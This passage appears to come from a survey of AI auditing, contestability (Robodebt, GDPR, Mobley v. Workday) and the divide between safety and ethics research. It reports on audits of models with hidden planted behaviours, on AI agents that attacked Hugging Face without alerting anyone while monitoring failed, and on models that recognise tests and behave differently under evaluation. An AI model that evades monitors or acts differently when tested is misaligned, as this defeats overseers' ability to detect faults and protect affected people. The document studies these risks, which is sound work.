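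With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. Instead of having the audited model answer as an assistant, the tool had it continue many different pieces of raw text written by a second AI model. Without the second model's help, the tool was no better than chat.

Tools that read or altered the models' internal workings did worse than the best tools without that access. They did raise average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. One tool, which pushed a model's activations toward honesty, lowered the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

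This result is better evidence that auditors need skill as well as access than that inside access doesn't help. The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn what it saw into the right guess. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model that newer ones have overtaken. And the most successful "outside" tools need control over the raw text that goes into the model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

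The success rates may also overstate how well the method works. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. The test had no penalty for nine wrong guesses, but an auditor who made nine false accusations against a company would soon lose its trust or end up in court.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried Petri, a program that turns short written scenarios into long test conversations with a model. The investigator did slightly worse overall, at 30.9 per cent, when given summaries of Petri's 50 most worrying conversations. But it detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a planted behaviour about animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios deal largely with high-stakes sabotage and weren't meant to cover every possible fault. New York's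 audits similarly cover race and sex but not age or disability. A clean result from either kind of audit is no evidence about faults it wasn't designed to detect.

### Who audits the leading AI companies

Even with better methods, outside auditors still need access to the models. Nearly everyone who worked on AuditBench belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They released the models and code, so outsiders can repeat the work, but outsiders can't run the same tools on a company's unreleased model without the company's permission. In early 2024, the only outside audits of leading private models that Casper and colleagues knew of were voluntary, and these relied mainly on testing without access to the models' internals.

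METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face went much further, because METR could read the agents' reasoning. But it was less independent than *Gender Shades* and more like a New York hiring audit, because OpenAI had invited METR and limited what it could investigate. METR published damaging findings, which an employer in New York might have kept to itself, but this depended on OpenAI's willingness to ask for an investigation.

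*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The focus on practices is sensible, because no test of a model would have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its staff. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They have experience of this kind of work but would also benefit from more demand for it.

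Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must have an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that an auditor may not serve for more than ten years in a row, and that a company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act also gives some researchers access to data. A company still hires its own auditor, but it can't avoid an audit by deciding that its use of an algorithm doesn't count. The audit checks whether the company has met duties that it can be fined for neglecting.

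Some members of the US Congress proposed in late 2026 to give government evaluators access to AI companies' systems. An evaluator paid by the government doesn't need to please the company, which removes one of the main weaknesses of New York's law. But New York's experience also shows that a public body can use its legal powers badly. According to the Comptroller's findings, as reported by DLA Piper, DCWP didn't follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. Evaluating AI agents would also take much more expertise than checking an impact ratio.

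New York requires annual audits, but when Gerchick and colleagues compared those from 2023 and 2024, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed in between, because the reports gave no version number. Agents can change even more often, so an auditor should at least record which model and instructions the results apply to. Someone also has to decide which changes call for a new audit.

### Systems that behave differently under test

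Cen and Alur give another reason for testing AI systems from outside. Recruiters who know that an auditor is watching can pretend to like applicants whom they would normally reject. Cen and Alur write that an AI system's results, by contrast, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. That is a fair assumption about a fixed scoring formula, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning about grading suggests that agents, like recruiters, may do this.

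Companies have long shown auditors a system that behaves better than the one customers get. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Casper and colleagues warn that an AI developer who knows an auditor's questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. The improvement after *Gender Shades* may partly reflect this kind of narrow correction. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and acknowledge that the companies might have fitted their software to them, although nobody had given the companies the collection.

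When a company tunes its product to a test, someone has decided to do so, and investigators may find emails that show it. Courts can then punish the company, as they punished Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests. But a model may come to behave differently when tested without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it, so an auditor who interviewed the staff and read every document might find nothing wrong. Rules against cheating are therefore less useful for models, and auditors need evidence that doesn't come from tests the model can easily recognize.

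New York's law is better on this point than on most others. It requires audits to use "historical data", meaning records of real decisions, and allows made-up test data only where there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the audit reports used historical data. An agent can't improve its behaviour for an auditor who is studying what it did last year. But real records have gaps in the data on race and sex, which spoiled many of New York's audits. They also contain no pairs of applicants who differ only in name, and they don't show how an agent would behave in a situation it hasn't yet faced.

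An auditor of the hiring agent could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the agent treats men's and women's names alike in a paired test, but the log of its real work has an impact ratio of 0.6. The men and women who really applied may differ in qualifications, a neutral requirement may be shutting women out, or the agent may have recognised the test. To check the last possibility, the auditor could add a few fictitious accountants' applications to an ordinary day's batch and see whether the names affect the agent's decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan did much the same with human employers, who didn't know they were being studied.

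## Contesting what an agent has done

An audit can show that the hiring agent passes over too many women, yet not help any of them individually. An accountant whom the agent rejected by mistake needs somebody to look at her case. Contestability covers five things she might need, and separating them makes it easier to see which are missing. Notice means that she learns of the decision and the machine's part in it. An explanation means that she learns what the decision was based on. An appeal lets her put her side to somebody with the power to change the decision. Reversal changes the outcome, and compensation pays for whatever a reversal can't restore.

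Organisations often provide only some of these. A bank may explain why it refused a loan but not allow an appeal. A court may cancel a debt years later, but that doesn't return the car somebody sold to pay it.

### From hearings to design

American constitutional law generally requires a government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking away their benefits, a requirement called due process. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automation was making both nearly worthless. Programmers changed the rules when they turned them into code. Colorado's benefits software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and a programming error imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so officials couldn't give people proper reasons. Hearing officers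 also tended to assume that the computer was right, which is known as automation bias.

Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail that records the rule it applied in each "mini-decision". Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. Courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its value, and hiring an expert who can find a fault in software may cost more than one family's benefits are worth. But the same fault may affect thousands of other families, and Citron thought courts should count them too.

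Private companies mostly don't owe people due process. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) proposed an individual right to contest AI decisions that would bind companies too, alongside audits and other checks on whole systems. They compared existing schemes by whether the law sets precise rules or a loose standard, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also what counts as a good complaint. One of their examples is the American law on credit card bills. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must investigate and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. So a private business can handle complaints in bulk if the law sets deadlines for it and makes it bear the cost of delay.

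Designers have asked what a system needs for people to be able to use such a right. Alfrink (2024) studies contestable AI, meaning systems that are "open and responsive to dispute" throughout their life. Alfrink and colleagues' 2022 framework lists features such as a way to request human review and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) extends the question to the whole chain of companies behind an AI product, which matters for agents because one company seldom builds and runs all the parts.

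### Robodebt

People could complain about Australia's Robodebt scheme, but their complaints changed nothing. From 2015, the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system used simple arithmetic to spread the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The average is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat the student as having earned and hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and demand repayment.

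The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme failed people at every stage of contesting a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the early letters in 2017 for leaving out important information, including the helpline number. To disprove a debt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Some appealed to a tribunal and won, because its members recognised that an average doesn't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department neither challenged those rulings in a higher court nor applied them to anybody else. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so others with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them.

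Each successful appeal corrected one debt but did not stop the government from using the formula. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, then a further A$475 million in 2025 after a royal commission exposed how much officials knew. The refunds came years late for people who had borrowed money to pay or had been pursued by debt collectors.

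### The cheapest change

An explanation can also tell a rejected person what to do differently. Researchers call such a change recourse, and Ustun, Spangher and Liu gave it a mathematical form in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). Let *x* be the person's case, written as a list of features, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system accepts the case and 0 if it rejects it. Recourse is the cheapest *x*′ that the person could actually reach and that the system would accept:

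minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = 1

The function *c* measures how much money, time or effort the change takes. Suppose a formula gives accountants 2 points for each year of experience and 4 for each professional certificate, and accepts anyone with 14. An accountant with four years and one certificate has 12. Either another year of work or another certificate would be enough. If the certificate takes three months, earning it gives the *x*′ with the lower *c*.

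This is useful advice if the system's facts about her were right. If it confused her with somebody of the same name, it rejected the other person's *x*, and she needs a correction. Recourse also leaves the rule itself unquestioned. Telling a mother that she would have passed without a gap in her employment doesn't answer the complaint that the gap shouldn't count.

Agents make the advice less reliable even when the facts and the rule are sound. A language model can accept a résumé on one run and reject it on the next, so *f*(*x*) has no fixed value. Suppose the agent passes the accountant's present résumé 30 per cent of the time and would pass it 60 per cent of the time with the certificate. She could study for three months and still be rejected. If the firm let her apply three times and the runs were independent, her present résumé would have a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once,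 so reapplying with the same résumé might be her easiest option. The firm could instead look for the easiest *x*′ that passes 95 per cent of the time, though that might require years of extra work from her.

The advice can also go out of date. If the vendor replaces the model while she is studying and the new one requires the equivalent of 17 points, her 16 are no longer enough. A firm could promise to honour its advice for a year, but then it would have to keep the old model or make an exception for her. A place among the top five also depends on how the other applicants score, so if ten people follow the same advice, at least five will still miss out.

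The formula also assumes a single decision, but the hiring agent has to find her, keep her profile, get a reply and rank her highly. A new certificate won't help if the agent's search terms never lead to her page, and she can't know which terms it will use next time.

### European law on automated decisions

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to a general right to contest. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

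The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA declined to reveal the details of its calculation and said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The bank had the score but couldn't explain it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed the loophole by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

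In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied in terms the customer could understand, so a mathematical formula wasn't enough. The agency had to show anything it considered a trade secret to the authority or court, which would decide what the customer could see. The court added that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers call recourse.

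Both rulings help candidates the hiring agent rejects. The manager picks from five names, but no person considers the candidates the agent dropped earlier. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. The firm could still argue that failing to contact a candidate isn't a significant effect. But it would struggle to state the principles the agent "actually applied", because the reasons a language model gives can leave out what influenced it.

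Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation uses a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, in making a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not give them a right to appeal the decision or have it reversed.

It is less clear when this right starts. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's original proposal for the delay also included the rules that define them. A company could therefore argue that the right covers no systems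 of this kind before December 2027. Two of the postponed duties would make the right usable: telling people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and keeping the system's logs for at least six months. Until those duties apply, an accountant might have a right to ask about a decision but not know that it was made.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

American courts now face the question that SCHUFA raised. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, whether or not it uses AI.

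In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, its software took part in deciding whom to reject instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She found nothing in the statutes that treats delegating this work to software differently from delegating it to a person.

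Workday could reply that an agent must be under the employer's control, and that employers can't see inside Workday's software. Chang answers that an employer has control even if it never uses it, because it can end the contract, switch off a feature, audit the results or overrule a rejection. This is a persuasive reading of the ordinary law of agency, which treats a lawyer as the client's agent even though the client can't direct the lawyer's professional judgement. It also doesn't depend on the guidance on AI in hiring that the federal government withdrew in 2025. But Chang would exclude vendors that only supply a database, so courts would have to decide how much weight a vendor's output carried.

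Judge Lin's later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. In May 2025 she let people over forty join the age claim as a group. At that stage, the only consequence is that other applicants are notified, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday then argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had held the same, HR Dive reported, but Judge Lin rejected the argument, according to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday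 calls the claims false and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

The case has established that a vendor can be sued as an employer's agent, at least in this court. Nobody has yet proved that Workday acted as an agent or that its software discriminated.

The applicants' main difficulty now is showing that the software ever assessed them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the group, saying that for most of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them. Workday adds that applicants described the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That is a fair point against blaming every rejection on AI, but it also shows that applicants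 can't tell from the outcome whether a person or a program caused it.

### The accountant nobody wrote to

The people suing Workday at least know that they applied. Suppose the hiring agent opens the profile of an accountant who has never heard of the firm, merges it with the profile of someone with the same name but no professional qualification, and drops the accountant from consideration. She would not know there was a decision to contest.

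She first needs to be notified. If the GDPR applies, a firm that collects somebody's data from another source generally has to tell them within a month. A firm whose agent has opened 4,000 profiles would probably rely on the exception for disproportionate effort, but that excuse is weak because an agent that can write to candidates could write to the others as well. The United States has no general rule requiring such a message. New York's notice requirement covers job candidates, and the firm could say she never was one.

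If she did find out, she would want to know why. The manager never saw her profile and can't tell her. The agent could give a plausible answer afterwards, but it could be wrong. A useful explanation needs the record that Citron wanted, made at the time and showing which pages the agent read, what requirement it applied and which version of the model was running. With it, she could quickly spot the wrong person's history among those pages.

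Next she needs somebody to appeal to. The firm gave the instructions, the vendor designed the product, another company trained the model and a professional network may have supplied the profile. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop in which 30 experts discussed such chains. The experts concluded that a person can oversee an agent only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand what happened, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. If the vendor keeps the logs, the manager lacks that information, even though the manager, not the vendor, has the authority to offer an interview.

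Whether the firm can reverse the agent's decision depends on timing. Before the interviews, the firm can correct the profile and rank the candidates again, though someone who already has an interview may lose it. Once the firm has hired someone else, it would be unfair to dismiss that person for the agent's mistake. The firm could offer the accountant an interview for its next vacancy, if there is one.

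That leaves compensation, which would be small. She lost a chance at a job, perhaps a slim one. If she was one of 20 equally good candidates and the job paid $10,000 a year more than her present one, the chance was worth about $500 for the first year, which is less than a lawyer would cost.

### Identifiers, logs and ways to undo

Several researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested identifiers that let outsiders know which agent they are dealing with, and links between an agent and a person or company that can be held accountable for it. They also proposed rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues (2025), describes digital credentials that show who authorised an agent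 and what it may do.

An identifier would help a candidate who gets a message from the agent. It could also help the accountant who got none, if the agent had to show it to the professional network when opening her profile. The network would then know which firm had sent the agent and could tell her, as some networks already tell members who has viewed their page. She still wouldn't know that the agent had dropped her, but she would know whom to ask. The network would have to agree to this, and some firms would prefer to search anonymously.

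Logs are more complicated, because a complete record of the search also contains information about thousands of people who never applied. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability. They suggest layered audit trails, limits on who may read each layer, and different storage periods for routine data and for evidence. The accountant could then see only the entry about her, while a regulator investigating discrimination could see every entry. A log also has to be hard to alter, since she may be complaining about the company that keeps it.

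The workshop also discussed agents that flag their own questionable actions and alert people before taking risks. Such self-reporting would be valuable if it worked, but none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a person. A firm is safer using a log the agent can't edit and a rule it can't skip than relying on the agent to report itself.

Some acts are easy to make reversible by delaying them. The agent could mark profiles as dropped without deleting them, hold its messages for a day and wait a week before closing the list. A sent message can't be taken back, so the firm could require a person to approve any message that commits it to something, such as a salary figure. These delays would take up much of the two weeks the manager has allowed, and people who approve messages all day may stop reading them.

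### Single appeals and collective complaints

Even a good appeals process might fail because agents act faster than people can review their actions. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue in the lawsuit. If one application in a thousand led to an appeal and each appeal took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 150 people a full year, which thousands of employers could manage between them. If one in ten led to an appeal, the reviews would take 15,000 people a full year, and employers would be tempted to hand the appeals to another agent.

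Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That is a good reason not to have people second-guess every score, but a weaker objection to an appeal that brings new facts, because a reviewer who learns that the agent read the wrong person's profile has information the agent lacked.

The more serious objection is that single appeals rarely reveal a pattern. A woman rejected because of a gap in her employment can't tell whether the agent rejects everyone with a gap, and the person who hears her appeal may just make an exception for her. People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since those with little time, money or confidence tend to give up. Robodebt continued for years while individuals were winning their cases.

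Collective complaints can deal with this. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to challenge decisions together, to guard against systems that don't serve the public. If 2,000 people have each lost a chance worth $500, their joint claim is worth $1 million, which is enough to pay for lawyers and a statistician. A group can also ask a court to change the rule for everybody. A regulator or a trade union could also bring such a complaint, without waiting for the accountant to discover what had happened to her.

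But a group's members have to be identified, and that takes the same records a single person would need. In the Workday case, the data the applicants obtained don't include anyone's age, and according to Workday, the applicants' expert therefore didn't analyse age. Judge Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each member will have to go on alone and prove, from records that other companies hold, that the software assessed them.

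## How separate the communities are, and whether they compete for attention

People who build agents can learn from Robodebt or *Mobley v. Workday* only if they hear about such cases. That is more likely if alignment researchers work with fairness researchers, or at least read their papers. Two studies have tried to measure how much contact the two groups have, and both found little.

### Who writes papers with whom

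To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The search returned many unrelated papers, so they used a language model to remove those that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they linked any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people from the same community, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if authors in two communities of equal size chose co-authors at random.

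The mixed authors, who are 51 per cent of the 4,564, make this figure hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links stay within their own community. For every 100 links between the two communities, those percentages imply 277 links among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, with no links left for a third group. The calculation must therefore either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. If it omits them, it ignores the people most likely to connect the two communities.

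The result also depends on the word lists. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a study of how to explain loan refusals could count as pure safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, draws the line differently and lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable topics within AI safety. On that definition, much of the ethics community belongs to the safety community.

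Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, though they measured this for authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 per cent of the chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, rather than from the divide between the communities.

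Chains of up to five steps link 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. This suggests some separation. But such chains link only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so the ethics community is itself scattered.

The study most needs a comparison with other pairs of fields. Without one, the 83.1 per cent figure could reflect either an unusual rift or ordinary specialisation. Machine translation researchers, for example, probably write few papers with robotics researchers, and nobody thinks the two groups are in conflict.

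### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers: everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and a similar number of safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, and the other for how far it integrates the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes of engagement. Leaving out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get, the results were:

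| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers were labelled disengaged. A paper got this label if it didn't discuss the tensions between the fields, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss them. A researcher who proposes a new fairness measure for loans has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover. The figure therefore shows how rarely the fields discuss each other, but is little evidence of why.

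Safety papers mention the other field more often than ethics papers do, 40 per cent of the time compared with 25 per cent. When they mention it, ethics researchers are more likely to confront the other field, and safety researchers are more likely to bridge the two. Ethics papers make up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety papers make up 38 of the 59 that bridge. Confrontation isn't always a fault. For example, Raji and colleagues' warning against assuming that AI works is confrontational but still useful to employers.

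The sorting is less certain than the percentages suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check.

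They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model called disengaged. If the model misclassified about 2 per cent of that group, it missed about 67 papers, which is more than the bridging category contains. A random sample of 100 would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of them.

### Problems that both fields work on

The two fields share more problems than their lack of contact suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain a model's behaviour, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how to document training data, how to govern AI and how to prevent misuse. But they often study these problems for different purposes. An ethics researcher may ask whether an explanation helps someone who was refused a loan, while a safety researcher examines a model's internal calculations to monitor or control it.

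The communities engage with each other most directly over human values. About 30 per cent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25 per cent with reward models, compared with about 10 per cent of disengaged papers for each. But confrontational papers deal with these subjects just as often. Some researchers use reward models to work on whose values a system should follow, while others doubt that a single target can represent values people disagree about.

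The two communities engage with each other much less on engineering. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with making models robust against attack, although 20 per cent of disengaged papers do. This gap could be harmful because one safeguard can undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic text had biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also found only six papers that engage across the fields on the safety of many AI systems together. Dwork and Ilvento's work on combined systems might have been useful there to people studying teams of agents.

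Roytburg and Miller want the fields to unify. They propose benchmarks that test a model's fairness and resistance to manipulation together, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers jointly. They also suggest that fairness audits use safety researchers' methods for studying a model's internals. Karvonen and Marks did something close to this when they reduced hiring bias by editing a model's activations.

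Jha and colleagues, who distinguish three meanings of "alignment", object that a map of who works with whom can't show whether the communities' aims conflict. People may work apart because their goals clash, because they trained in different methods, or because they have divided up the work. The objection is right, so the separation is not evidence of a conflict. Jha and colleagues also describe Roytburg and Miller's result as a finding about citations, but it is about co-authorship. The difference matters because researchers can learn from people they never work with, which citations would measure better.

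### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Even if their aims are compatible, the communities may compete for attention and money. Critics have said since 2016 that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does, and the letters of 2023 made this a common complaint. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models urgently need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers have fewer resources.

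*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

They find little support for any of these. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Companies still have to deal with present harms. In 2024, Google took its image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That year, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

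Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. The paper's examples show that present harms still got attention, but not that they got as much as they would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about current harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

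### What alarming headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly tested one part of the claim. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the result. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

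Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. All groups in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

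One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain.

These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they can't show what years of such coverage do. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a government institute with 100 researchers has to divide their time between the two. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and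 regulators' attention.

Extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning organisations, found that messages about extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. People were made more concerned by messages about harms closer to their own lives, such as job loss or damage to their mental health. Bias may therefore have to compete for attention with other present harms as well as with extinction.

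### Money, staff and legislation

Evidence about funding is the scarcest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding may be a main cause of confrontation between the fields, but they didn't study it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but this doesn't show whether those organisations would have received more if funders hadn't also supported work on extinction risk. To find out, someone would have to check whether individual funders cut their spending on fairness when they began funding that work. They may not have, since a donor who gives money to prevent an AI catastrophe might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics.

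The evidence about official experts is better, and in two prominent cases bias was dropped from their agenda. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Other programmes in the department would deal with those issues, while the institute studied threats such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The AI Now Institute saw the change as a turn towards defence.

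Fear of extinction explains at most part of this change. Kyle warned that AI models might become dangerous, but most of the letter is about crime and national security, including crimes that people already commit. According to Fortune (2025), Kyle also presented the change as a way to help AI grow the economy, and the institute's chair said its focus had always been security. If the chair is right, bias lost less attention than the announcement suggests.

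The second case is closer to what the critics describe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It still includes some harms that already occur, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent.

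The report explains that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, assess the wider effects of AI. That is a reasonable division of labour if the panel gives bias proper attention and governments listen to the panel as much as to the report. Governments started these reports after a 2023 summit on AI safety, so without concern about advanced AI, the reports that once covered bias might not exist.

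The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model compare about 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents, mostly American, with a list of AI risks. The subjects covered most included security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. Those covered least included the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, concentration of power and environmental harm. Each group contains concerns of both communities, which suggests that attention to extinction has not displaced all other risks in these documents.

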